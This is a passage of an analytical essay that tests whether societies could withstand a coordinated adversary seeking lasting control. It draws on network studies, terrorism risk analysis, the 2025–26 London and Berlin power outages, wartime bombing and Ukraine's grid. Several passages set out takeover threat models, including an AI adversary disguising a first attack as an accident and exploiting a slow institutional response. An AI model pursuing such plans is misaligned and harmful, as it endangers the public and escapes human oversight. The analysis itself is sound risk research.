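Unlike a storm, an attacker can look for weak points. An attacker can also strike again during repairs, which the crews who restored Spain's grid in April 2025 did not have to worry about. Attackers can wait for a freezing weekend, hide the cause of a failure so that engineers look in the wrong place, and change plans when a defense works. If these advantages are large, the record of accidents makes institutions look safer than they are.

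The opposite view is that attacks are harder to carry out than they seem and provoke a stronger response than accidents do. Attackers have to keep their plans secret, they make mistakes, and they give people an enemy to unite against. The two views are compatible because the first is mainly about the initial attack and the second about its aftermath.

### Random losses and chosen ones

The best-known evidence that targeted losses do more damage than random ones comes from *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000). The three physicists generated two kinds of network on a computer, each with 10,000 points, or nodes, and 20,000 links. In one kind, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called a scale-free network, most nodes had only a few links and a small number of hubs had very many. The physicists then removed nodes, either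 at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

Removing 5 percent of the nodes at random made no difference to the scale-free network, because nearly all of them had few connections. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled the average distance between nodes, and removing about 18 percent this way broke the network into many small pieces. In the evenly connected network, removing the best-connected nodes did hardly more damage than removing nodes at random. A map of the Internet behaved like the scale-free network. Losing 2.5 percent of its nodes at random had no effect, but losing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the average distance. A network with hubs can therefore survive accidents for years and still be very vulnerable to an attack on its hubs.

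Later research found that fewer networks fit this picture than the physicists had suggested. *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) examined the Internet's routers. According to the summary in *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005), they lack most of the features that scale-free models predict. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) tested nearly 1,000 networks of many kinds and found the strongest evidence of scale-free structure in only 4 percent.

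Power grids need a further correction because, when a line fails, its electricity redistributes across the grid and may overload a line far away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated this in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared the resulting blackouts with predictions based only on a map of the grid.

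Attackers kept their advantage in this more realistic model. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72 percent, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes. But the map predicted individual blackouts poorly. The correlation between the connections lost on the map and the size of the blackout was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match, and many failures that barely changed the map caused very large blackouts. The kind of attack that did the most damage on the map was also different from the kind that did the most damage in the simulation. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) also reports that targeted removal broke up standard test grids much faster than random removal, but that the map only weakly predicted how severe the blackouts were.

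An attacker therefore needs good information as well as a list of hubs. Hines and colleagues had to request their grid data from a US regulator, which restricts access to it. Keeping such data secret can reduce an attacker's advantage, though it does nothing to prevent accidents.

Defenders can also use maps. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) links the European buildings where Internet networks exchange traffic to the electrical substations that probably supply them. Losing the most-shared 16 percent of these substations would cut power to half of the exchange sites, not counting backup power. In its model, an attacker who disables ten substations takes 167 of 1,394 sites offline. If the owners first strengthen the ten substations its method selects, the loss falls to 47. The best choice of substations depends on the threat, so a plan made for accidents may protect the wrong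 ones against an attacker.

### Guarding one target moves the attack

Many official methods for ranking terrorist threats use the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage it would do. A similar calculation works well for floods because a higher sea wall does not change the chance of a storm. A terrorist who sees a strong defense may go elsewhere. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that this kind of formula, which the US Department of Homeland Security was using, can direct money to the wrong places. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, extended the criticism to the methods engineers use to estimate the risk of accidents. Terrorists can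 research several options before they decide, so the probability of each attack depends partly on what the defenders do.

Suppose a successful attack on a city's railway station would cause $100 million in damage, and one on its market $90 million. Without guards, either attack has an 80 percent chance of success. The city can afford enough guards to cut that chance to 20 percent at one site, or to 50 percent at both. In the past, attackers chose the station 70 percent of the time.

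| Plan | Expected loss per attack if attackers keep their old habits | Expected loss if the attacker picks the best target |
|---|---|---|
| No guards | $77.6 million | $80 million |
| All guards at the station | $35.6 million | $72 million |
| Guards divided equally | $48.5 million | $50 million |

An analyst who relied on past attacks would put all the guards at the station. An attacker who noticed them would go to the market, so the guards would reduce the expected loss by only $8 million, compared with $30 million if they were divided between the two sites. The city could do as well as dividing them by sending all the guards to one site, picked secretly and at random each day, because the attacker would then face an average success rate of 50 percent at either site. This unpredictability helps because the attacker is watching the defenses, so it would be useless against a flood.

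The alternative Cox recommended follows the same reasoning. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses the defense that leaves the attacker with the least damaging option.

The Department of Homeland Security made a similar mistake on a much larger scale in the bioterrorism risk assessment it completed in 2006. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that mathematical errors had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support. It also criticized the assessment for not treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries. A later National Academies review warned that the department needed more in-house experts to avoid misusing such tools. The case supports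 the low-bar argument's first premise, because better methods existed and would have cost little.

Real attackers do switch targets. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and attacks in which terrorists seized a building and held hostages. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes kidnappings and similar operations as replacing hijackings one for one.

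The evidence is thinner than this suggests. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, summarizes a systematic review that also found an increase in other attacks after airports tightened security. Across all attacks combined, the extra security had no statistically significant effect. Terrorists may have fully replaced hijackings with other attacks, or the benefit may have been too small for the data to show. A review of counterterrorism in general, summarized by Public Safety Canada, found almost no high-quality evaluations of any measure. Counting attacks also ignores how bad they are. If terrorists preferred hijacking because it served them best, forcing them to switch had some value even if they attacked just as often.

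Switching targets also helps some attackers more than others. A group that wants publicity can attack almost anything, but a group that wants lasting control over a country has to deal with its army. Protecting the few targets that a takeover plan must include should therefore be more effective than protecting one of a thousand crowded places.

### Secrets and mistakes

Unlike an accident, an attack needs planning, and it can fail long before it starts if someone gives the plan away. Small groups are much more likely than large ones to keep an attack secret. If each member has a 2 percent chance each month of giving it away, by talking too much, getting arrested or making an error, three people have a 48 percent chance of keeping the secret for a year, while 20 people have less than a 1 percent chance. AI agents might keep secrets better than people, because they have no friends to confide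 in, or worse, because their developers can read much of what they write.

Attackers also lose control of their own weapons, as the makers of NotPetya did when it spread to a Russian oil company. Once an attack has begun, people can see how it works. On September 11, 2001, hijackers seized four American airliners. Passengers on the fourth learned by phone what had happened to the others and fought back, about 70 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. Their plane crashed in Pennsylvania short of its target, killing everyone on board. The hijackers had relied on passengers believing that they would survive if they stayed calm. That belief had protected people in earlier hijackings, but these passengers abandoned it within a morning, without any institution having to act.

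### Does an enemy unite people?

Governments reacted quickly to the September 11 attacks too. NATO invoked its collective defense clause for the first time the next day, and the United States began bombing Afghanistan after 26 days, less than half the time it later took to begin nationwide measures against COVID-19. In Gallup's polls, President George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 to 90 percent within two weeks of the attacks, while President Donald Trump's rose only from 44 to 49 percent in March 2020.

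This comparison exaggerates the difference between an enemy and a virus. Trump was an unusually divisive president, and some European leaders gained much more support during the first weeks of the pandemic. The 2001 attacks were also sudden and visible, while the virus spread unseen for weeks. A storm or an earthquake can also produce a fast response because it is sudden and visible.

An enemy can also divide people. In March 2004, three days before a national election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Millions marched together in grief the next day, but this unity did not make them support the government's policies. The government blamed Basque separatists, although evidence soon pointed to Islamist terrorists. Many voters felt misled, and the government lost the election. The new government withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq.

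Fast responses can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the September 11 attacks. Brown University's Costs of War project puts the cost of the wars after 2001 at about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. Ordinary people overreacted too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the attacks because people drove instead of flying.

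Spending on security at home has also drawn criticism. An analysis quoted by Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, compares an American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack with the risk from home appliances. It concludes that, outside war zones, terrorism does too little damage to justify substantially higher spending. The comparison helps check panic, but it has the same weakness as the formula that Cox criticized. Attackers may have killed so few people partly because defenders spent so much, and past deaths are a poor guide to the worst attack someone might attempt next.

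Mobilization thus puts attackers at a disadvantage, but how much it helps defenders depends on whether they correctly identify the enemy. A coordinated adversary could even plan to exploit overreaction by provoking two countries into fighting each other.

### A substation fire and an arson

Two recent power failures allow a rough comparison between an accident and an attack. Late on March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a substation in west London that supplies part of Heathrow Airport. The police found nothing suspicious. NESO, Britain's grid operator, describes the effects in its *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025). On the morning of January 3, 2026, arsonists set fire to a bridge carrying high-voltage cables in southwest Berlin. *Resilienz in Berlin* (2026), by Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues, covers the effects of that attack and is the report of a commission appointed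 by Berlin's mayor.

| | North Hyde, March 2025 | Berlin, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Electrical fault, probably from moisture | Arson |
| Lost power | 71,655 homes and businesses | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses |
| Early recovery | About 42,000 customers back within an hour | Two hospitals back by the first evening |
| Power back for households | After about 12.5 hours | On the fifth day |
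| Wider effects | Heathrow closed for most of a day | Days without heating in freezing weather |

The Berlin outage affected fewer customers than the London one but lasted at least seven times as long, partly because it was deliberate. In London, other substations could take over the supply, whereas the Berlin fire destroyed several cables at a point where they ran together. According to Grüne Berlin (2026), the city's Green party, an incident in 2019 had already shown that a main line and its backup can burn together if they share a bridge. An accident might hit such a bridge only once in decades, but an attacker can target it. A program to separate such cables was half finished when the arsonists struck.

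But an accident also hit a critical point in London, when Heathrow lost one of its three independent power supply points. More than 1,300 flights were canceled, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers, and New Energy World reports that over 270,000 passenger journeys were disrupted. Heathrow knew that losing one supply point would shut down essential systems, and that switching to the others would take 10 to 12 hours. It accepted this because it thought such a loss unlikely. The companies supplying its power told NESO they had not known about the problem.

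The fire was avoidable. A test in July 2018 found so much moisture in part of the transformer that the owner's guidance called for replacing that part. Nobody acted on the result, and the owner repeatedly postponed the transformer's basic maintenance. This neglect caused an international disruption without an attacker.

The delays in the Berlin authorities' response had little to do with the arson. The first public warning went out almost three hours after the fire began. The mayor suggested declaring a major emergency that Saturday, but the decision belonged to the city's interior minister, who made it on Sunday afternoon, according to the government's answer to Berlin's state parliament. Until then, it was often unclear who was responsible for what, and some resources were unavailable.

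Broemme and colleagues found that usable emergency generators stood idle while others were brought in from western Germany. Nobody had planned how to deliver fuel, and at one clinic 1,800 liters of diesel lasted about 20 hours. Gas or district heating still reached almost every house, but residents had no electricity to ignite their boilers or run the pumps, which need only 20 to 30 watts. About 95 percent of Berlin's solar installations could not have helped, because they do not work without the grid.

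Despite these failures, nobody was hurt, and the outage affected only about 3 percent of Berlin's population. The commission warned against using the outage as a model for a citywide crisis. The arsonists also left the repair crews alone, so the outage shows how well Berlin copes with a single attack but not how well it would cope with a sustained campaign.

The attack did mobilize the government, which had decided on 66 measures by January 27. Members of the Abgeordnetenhaus then asked it to explain them. The commission wants essential organizations to be able by 2029 to run for ten days without outside help. Identifying suspects took longer. In mid-July, *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin* (Koch-Klaucke, 2026) reported that investigators had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough. Four days later, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reported that they had apparently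 identified suspects.

Meanwhile there were more suspected attacks. In June a substation fire cut power to thousands of households in Reutlingen, and security officials suspected left-wing extremists (ntv, *Ermittler sehen bei Reutlingen-Blackout linksextremistisches Muster*, 2026). In October an unknown group claimed responsibility for an arson that had apparently cut power in another part of Berlin (Steinmüller, *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin*, 2026). Whether or not these people were imitating the January attack, the new measures had not yet made such attacks impossible.

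### Which weaknesses carry over

Neglected repairs, shared cable routes and slow switching between supplies are at least as dangerous in an attack as in an accident. A burned cable is useless whether the fire was accidental or deliberate, and an attacker can look for the places where losing one would do the most damage. Confusion over who may declare an emergency, poor fuel planning and dependence on mobile phones hamper the response in both cases. Accidents are therefore good evidence about these weaknesses, and investigating accidents properly is a cheap way to find out what an attacker could exploit.

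A good reliability record does not predict how well a system will withstand an attack. The average Berlin household was without power for only 8.6 minutes in 2024, less than the German average of 11.7, but that figure reflects how often equipment fails by itself. Heathrow similarly judged the loss of a supply point unlikely, which might have been right about accidents and still badly wrong about attacks. Repair times after accidents are best treated as minimums, since an attacker may return while crews are working.

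Institutions were slow to recognize COVID-19, and they would be similarly slow to recognize some attacks but not others. Attackers who stay hidden can benefit from the same delays, as the SolarWinds spies did for months. Those who cause sudden, visible harm should expect a much faster reaction, though perhaps against the wrong target. An adversary seeking lasting control would probably have to reveal itself eventually, but it could choose when and try to make its first attack look like an accident or somebody else's work.

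## Recovery from war and disaster

The Berlin arsonists struck once, whereas wartime bombers may return for years. Yet many of the cities that bombers flattened are large and prosperous today. This is the best evidence that societies are resilient, meaning they can absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and recover. An adversary seeking lasting control must therefore prevent recovery as well as cause disruption.

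### Bombed cities in Japan

By the end of World War II, American bombing had destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people. In some cities, half the inhabitants died or fled. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) asked whether the bombing permanently changed which cities were large. They followed about 300 cities, selected by prewar size, and tested whether those that shrank most between 1940 and 1947 grew fastest afterwards. Some cities may have been shrinking for other reasons, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of the decline that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings.

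On average, the bombed cities fully recovered what they had lost relative to other cities. Yamada and Yamada (2021) estimate that this took less than 20 years. Davis and Weinstein's follow-up study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), found that a typical city even recovered the same industries it had before the war.

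One explanation is that people return to the same places because bombs cannot destroy a good harbor or a flat plain. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* tested this inside Hiroshima with data on individual city blocks. The destroyed center was again the main hub of business within five years, but the measured advantages of its location do not explain why. The study's model attributes the recovery to the benefits of being near other people and firms. In the same model, the center could also never recover because nobody expects anyone else to return. People can expect others to return much more easily once the bombing has stopped.

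These comparisons detect only changes in relative size. Suppose two cities have 100,000 people each, and bombing cuts one to 60,000. If both later settle at 80,000, the bombed city has regained its relative size, although the two together have lost a fifth of their people. Population figures also count newcomers, so a city's population can recover even if many of the original families are still worse off.

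### Vietnam and Laos

*The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) uses US military records to measure how heavily each of 584 districts was bombed during the most intense bombing campaign in history. Comparing heavily bombed districts with the rest could mislead, because they may already have been poorer or richer. The study therefore also uses each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the line that divided North and South Vietnam. Diplomats chose the line in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with local economies, and the bombing was heaviest near it. If being near the line affected later development only through the bombing, distance from it can be used to separate the effect of the bombs from that of earlier differences in wealth.

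Heavier bombing in Vietnam had no robust negative effect on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density through 2002. Consumption in the worst-hit areas still lagged somewhat in the early 1990s, then caught up. The replication files, *impact bombing vietnam*, include later corrections to district locations and to which districts had belonged to South Vietnam, so the original estimates are not the final ones.

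As in Japan, the method cannot measure how much the war harmed the country as a whole, since even unbombed districts belonged to a poor and isolated state. Miguel and Roland also caution that recovery was rapid "under certain conditions" and might differ in other countries.

Studies of Laos, unlike those of neighboring Vietnam, have found lasting economic harm from American bombing. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) reports that the bombing has held back economic growth and the move out of farming. Yamada and Yamada found no robust lasting effect in the south but harm in the north 40 years later. Unexploded bombs are a likely reason for the difference from Vietnam. Up to 30 percent of the small bombs dropped on Laos failed to explode, and they still make it dangerous to plow or build.

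### German factories, oil and railways

City comparisons show what happened after the bombing stopped. The best source on how an economy copes during an attack is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). President Roosevelt ordered the Survey in 1944, and its staff of more than 1,000 civilians and soldiers inspected factories, collected German records and interviewed officials.

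German arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, while Allied bombers attacked cities and a wide range of industries. Germany's air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942. The economy had begun the war with considerable spare capacity, including factories that ran only one shift a day. Machine tools often survived when factory roofs collapsed, and managers moved production to other sites.

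The Survey estimated that Germany would have produced about 9 percent more in 1943 and 17 percent more in 1944 without the bombing. Output still rose to record levels, so the economy was far from collapse.

Results changed when the Allies concentrated on fuel and transport, which everything else depended on. In May 1944 they began sustained attacks on the plants that made fuel from coal. Monthly production at these plants fell from 316,000 tons to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, leaving little fuel for new aircraft. Attacks on railways and canals stopped coal from reaching factories and power stations, and weekly loadings of railway cars fell from about 900,000 in the summer of 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Meilinger (2011), in *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*, describes the result as a cascading failure of the whole economy. Meilinger, a retired air force officer, was writing for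 an air force magazine, but the loading figures support his description.

Repair crews at the Leuna fuel plant could restore production quickly after a single attack, but they could not keep up with repeated bombing. Bombers shut the plant down on May 12, 1944, and several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. After a second attack on May 28, they restarted it within a week and reached 75 percent of capacity by early July. The attacks continued, and although the crews remained as skilled as they had been at the start, Leuna averaged 9 percent of its capacity over 22 attacks.

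Whether repairs can keep up depends heavily on how often the attacker returns. Suppose each attack puts a plant out of action for four days and then crews restore it completely:

| Time between attacks | Share of time the plant runs | Share if repairs take two days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 80% | 90% |
| 10 days | 60% | 80% |
| 5 days | 20% | 60% |
| 4 days | 0% | 50% |

A society can look resilient for months and then fail quickly because attacks become slightly more frequent, even if its people are as skilled as before. Spare parts and faster repairs matter most when a society is close to failing.

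Both halves of the German record count against part of the low-bar argument. Broad bombing did damage, but not enough, and the Allies took years to find a combination of targets that worked, despite having thousands of heavy bombers and excellent analysts. But later attackers can learn from the results. The Survey concluded that attacks on Germany's power stations and substations would also have had serious effects. The Allies never made power facilities a main target, but Russia has in Ukraine.

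### Ukraine's power system

Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann (2026), in *Lessons from last winter*, write that Russia at first preferred to disrupt the Ukrainian grid rather than destroy it, apparently because it wanted to restart the grid quickly after occupying the country. From the second winter of attacks, it also attacked turbines and boilers, which take longer to replace. In the winter of 2025/26, it concentrated on the heat and power supply of large cities.

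*Ukraine's Energy Security*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and later reports allow a rough account of the losses. The table gives generating capacity in gigawatts (GW). The figures do not all cover the same kinds of power plant.

| Time | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Before 2022 | About 38 GW |
| After the first year of the war | About 19 GW |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | About 13 GW |
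| October 2025, after repairs | 17.6 GW expected |
| Winter 2025/26, after more attacks | 10.5 to 12 GW |

For the first year, the IEA counts capacity lost to occupation as well as to damage. The 2024 figure follows from an IEA finding, summarized by ReliefWeb, that about two-thirds of the original capacity was then occupied, damaged or destroyed.

Ukraine's electricity demand can reach 18 GW in cold weather. Even with about 2 GW of imports, the country was short by roughly 4 to 5.5 GW at peak times last winter. Operators cut off districts in turn, which kept supply and demand in balance and prevented the uncontrolled collapse that Spain suffered. The average region was without power for almost 12 hours on February 8, 2026, but for under two hours by early March. *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* reports a shortage that spring of only 1 GW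 when no air strikes were under way.

Stubbe and colleagues credit air defenses and repair crews. Crews often restored transmission equipment within hours or days, using stockpiled parts and improvised repairs. More than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. Some towns reduced their dependence on the grid. In Mykolaiv, solar panels and batteries kept the water utility's pumps running through a blackout of about 12 hours in January. Kyiv's west bank coped better than its east bank after attacks on large heating plants, partly because it had many small boiler houses.

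Foreign supplies made much of this possible. By September 2025 Ukraine had imported more than €2.5 billion worth of batteries since the invasion. Partners delivered 4,466 pieces of energy equipment, including generators and transformers, in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Delo.ua's *Україна отримала майже 4,5 тис. одиниць енергетичного обладнання з початку року* (2026). Large transformers remain hard to get because manufacturers around the world have long waiting lists.

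After four years of war, Ukraine's defenses were still well short of optimal. Until January 17, 2026, a price cap made it unattractive to sell electricity to Ukraine during shortages. After the regulator raised the cap, average imports rose from 775 MW to over 1,700 MW. The change required no new equipment and could have come earlier, though imported power is expensive. In Kyiv, a district of 260,000 people still depended on one high-voltage substation and one power and heating plant. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reported on September 1 that plans to prepare for the next winter were only 47 percent complete.

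That winter has started badly. Russia launched more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November, according to Ukrainian ministry figures in ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Many used faster drones. NV's *Why autumn Russian strikes are already cutting power* (2026) cites a military analyst who said that air defenses, which once stopped 80 to 90 percent of incoming weapons, could no longer do so reliably. Meduza's *Russian strikes trigger emergency power outages in several Ukrainian regions* (2026) reports that an attack on November 3 also cut off water across Kyiv.

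Russia also seems to be attacking repair crews. An analyst told NV that Russian forces hit a facility, wait for the crew to arrive and then strike again, and Ukraine's energy minister made the same accusation in December (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). Repairs around Kyiv were taking four days by mid-November, and only a third of Ukraine's transformers had shielding (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*).

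By November 25 some places had no power for 16 hours a day. The worst cuts were generally in the east, and Russia had again failed to shut down the nuclear plants and block imports, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026). Most regions had scheduled cuts around the clock in early December. Experts cited in LB.ua's *Росія намагається розєднати енергосистему України а імпорт критично дорожчає* (2026) forecast a winter shortage of 2.57 to 6 GW, with high prices limiting imports from the European Union.

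Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI, a British defense institute, told ABC News that the attacks were overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who runs a Ukrainian energy research center, told NV on November 3, before another month of strikes, that he saw no engineering reason to expect a total collapse, though he added that the grid could not operate without foreign money. Both can be right, because a grid can leave homes dark for most of the day and still keep hospitals and pumps running.

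Ukraine is stronger evidence of resilience than Japan or Vietnam, because its people have kept a damaged power grid running while the attacks continue. Russia, a large military power, has tried for four years to break the grid. It has caused severe, repeated disruption but has not gained control of the country that way.

### How people behave

Repairs depend on people turning up for work, and governments have often feared that they would not. Before World War II, a group of British psychiatrists warned of three to four million psychiatric casualties within six months if bombing began. Nothing close to this happened during the Blitz. In Germany, the Strategic Bombing Survey found that bombed civilians lost faith in victory but went on working as long as they had the means. It attributed this partly to the power of a police state over its people.

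The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli spent half a century studying how people behave in disasters. In 1963 he helped found the Disaster Research Center in Ohio, which sent interviewers to hundreds of floods, earthquakes, explosions and other emergencies. They seldom found mass panic, meaning people fleeing with no thought for others. Survivors usually looked for their families, helped strangers and kept to familiar roles. Quarantelli found that people panicked only under particular conditions, above all when they believed that the last way out was about to close and that nobody would help.

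Later researchers largely agree. The psychologist John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London transport bombings, many of whom had waited in dark, smoke-filled tunnels. Survivors described far more helping than selfishness, and Drury argues that the shared danger made strangers feel like a group. On September 11, 2001, boat crews took several hundred thousand people off Manhattan in about nine hours. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied the evacuation, found that it began without a plan or central command.

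Officials sometimes do more harm than the public they distrust. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, news reports described murder and looting on a scale that later investigations did not confirm. The mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop search and rescue and go after looters. The researchers Lee Clarke and Caron Chess use the term "elite panic" for leaders' exaggerated fear of the public.

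This research weakens the case that societies fall apart as soon as disaster strikes, but it has limits. It relies on survivors' memories, and most of the emergencies it covers were short, local and nobody's fault. Quarantelli himself documented widespread looting on the island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. During New York's 1977 blackout, looters damaged more than 1,600 stores in a city that already had high unemployment and deep resentments. Cooperation seems least reliable where people already distrust each other or blame each other for the crisis, and a coordinated adversary could try to create those conditions.

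### Losses that last

A 2014 paper by the economists Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina challenges the optimistic findings most directly. They reconstructed the winds of some 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008, calculated each country's yearly exposure, and compared its growth after a bad year with its growth at other times. Since nobody can choose when a cyclone arrives, the timing works much like a natural experiment.

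After a cyclone, national income fell below its earlier trend and did not return to it within 20 years. A cyclone year at the 90th percentile left income per person 7.4 percent lower two decades later, about the same as losing 3.7 years of normal growth. Annual growth was only slightly slower than before, but it stayed that way for about 15 years, so a casual observer might never connect the loss with the storm. The pattern was the same in rich and poor countries.

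Hsiang and Jina's finding conflicts less with the findings on Japan and Vietnam than it seems to, because those studies compare places within a country and would miss a loss that everyone shared. Hsiang and Jina measure the country as a whole, where such a loss would appear. However, their estimate assumes that growth would otherwise have followed its earlier pattern, and other events can distort the estimate more the further ahead it reaches.

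Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues (2013) found less long-term harm when they compared each disaster-struck country with a weighted mix of similar countries. Only the very largest disasters had a lasting effect on output, and that effect disappeared without Iran and Nicaragua, where revolutions followed the disasters. Taken at face value, this suggests that a society's political order can be more fragile than its economy.

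People can also recover when their city does not. New Orleans had about 485,000 residents in 2000 and 384,000 in 2020, though it was already shrinking before Katrina. Using tax records, the economists Tatyana Deryugina, Laura Kawano and Steven Levitt found that within a few years of the storm, the people who had lived there had higher incomes than similar people from other cities. Many had moved to places with better jobs, which people could not do in a disaster that covered the world.

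### What the recoveries had in common

Japan and Vietnam recovered with outside help after the attacks on them ended. Allied bombing of Japan stopped in August 1945, and the war in Vietnam ended in 1975. The United States sent Japan about $2 billion in aid during the occupation, and the Soviet Union supported Vietnam. Ukraine has recovered repeatedly during its war, but it relies even more on outsiders. Spain also relied on power from France and Morocco to recover overnight from its 2025 blackout, which happened in peacetime.

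An adversary that attacked many countries at once would remove much of this help. Poland could hardly spare transformers if its own substations were burning, and a factory with a three-year waiting list could not quickly supply a continent. The historical record is therefore a much better guide to attacks that leave strong, friendly countries untouched than to the worldwide attack that the low-bar argument is about. A worldwide attack would also be much harder to carry out.

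The record also leaves out many of the failures. Raiders or invaders destroyed the trading city of Ugarit, on the Syrian coast, around 1185 BC, and nobody rebuilt it. The Norse settlements in Greenland disappear from written records after 1408. After 1492, repeated epidemics and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas, and many societies there lost both their languages and the people who might have recorded what happened. Economists cannot compare growth rates before and after the disaster for any of these societies.

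Suppose that 60 of 100 badly damaged societies recover and 40 do not. If 90 percent of those that recover leave usable records but only 20 percent of the others do, historians will find 54 recoveries and eight failures, an apparent recovery rate of 87 percent instead of 60. Davis and Weinstein avoided this problem among cities by choosing them according to their size before the war, so a city that disappeared would have counted against recovery. They could not avoid it among countries, because all their cities were in Japan, which survived.

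The Japanese recovery also took much longer than a takeover might. Regaining relative size within 20 years is impressive for a city, but it would not help a government that had to resist an adversary in the next month. The repair crews at Leuna and in Ukraine are therefore more relevant than the rebuilding of Hiroshima to the low-bar argument's fourth premise, that the response would come too late.

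### Recovery under new rulers

A city can regrow after an attack that permanently destroys its state. In 146 BC Roman soldiers destroyed Carthage, the capital of Rome's great rival in North Africa, and sold the survivors into slavery. A century later Rome founded a colony on the site, and it grew into one of the largest cities of the empire. A study of city sizes would count this as a complete recovery, even though the Carthaginian state no longer existed.

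Germany and Japan had gentler versions of this experience. Their cities and industries revived after 1945, but Allied armies had occupied both countries and removed their governments. American officials drafted Japan's new constitution, and the occupation there lasted until 1952. Population, output and consumption do not measure who governs, so even a strong recovery in all three is weak evidence against lasting control.

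The Allies needed large armies on the ground as well as bombing to gain that control, and they needed local cooperation. In Japan, the occupiers governed mainly through the existing ministries, so the officials and railway workers who helped the country recover also made it easier for the occupiers to run the country. Resilience can help a conqueror as well as the defenders, which may be why Russia at first tried not to wreck the Ukrainian grid.

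## Why human attackers have not gained decisive power

The Allies needed vast armies to gain lasting control of Germany and Japan. Modern institutions look much easier to attack, since guards miss weapons and spies stay in networks for years. It is therefore puzzling that no state, gang or sect has used this weakness to gain a decisive advantage, especially since some had money, skill and few scruples. If something other than good defense held them back, the low-bar argument depends on whether the same thing would hold back an AI system.

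Human attackers have seized single countries but never the whole world. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and in about half of them the plotters held power for at least a week. In December 2024 the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, then on the US list of terrorist organizations, took Damascus 11 days after starting an offensive, largely because government soldiers stopped fighting. A state with weak institutions can evidently fall within days. But coup leaders usually start inside the army, and whoever takes a country still faces more than 190 other governments.

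### Most weak targets are not worth attacking

Computer crime presents a smaller version of the same puzzle. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why everyone isn't hacked every day. In one survey they cite, 90 percent of users had the same password on several accounts, and 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date. Yet criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5 percent of users a year.

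Their answer is that attackers have to make a profit across everyone they attack. If an attack reaches many users at a total cost of *C*, the expected profit is

(1 − *F*) × Σ *p<sub>i</sub>G<sub>i</sub>* − *C*,

where *F* is the probability that a bank or other service blocks the fraud, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that user *i* falls for the attack, and *G<sub>i</sub>* is what the attacker would gain from that user. The more care a user takes, the lower *p<sub>i</sub>* is. Someone attacking one particular person can look for that person's weakest point. Someone attacking a crowd gets the average result, so if enough people are careful, the attack loses money and the careless escape too. In Varian's terms, the crowd has a total-effort defense even though each member may have a glaring weak link.

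Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1 percent of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 percent of people and the bank username for 1 percent. The attack then opens one account per million people. If that account holds $100 and 100 criminals try the same attack, each can expect to earn $1 for investigating a million people. So how common a weakness is matters at least as much as how severe it is.

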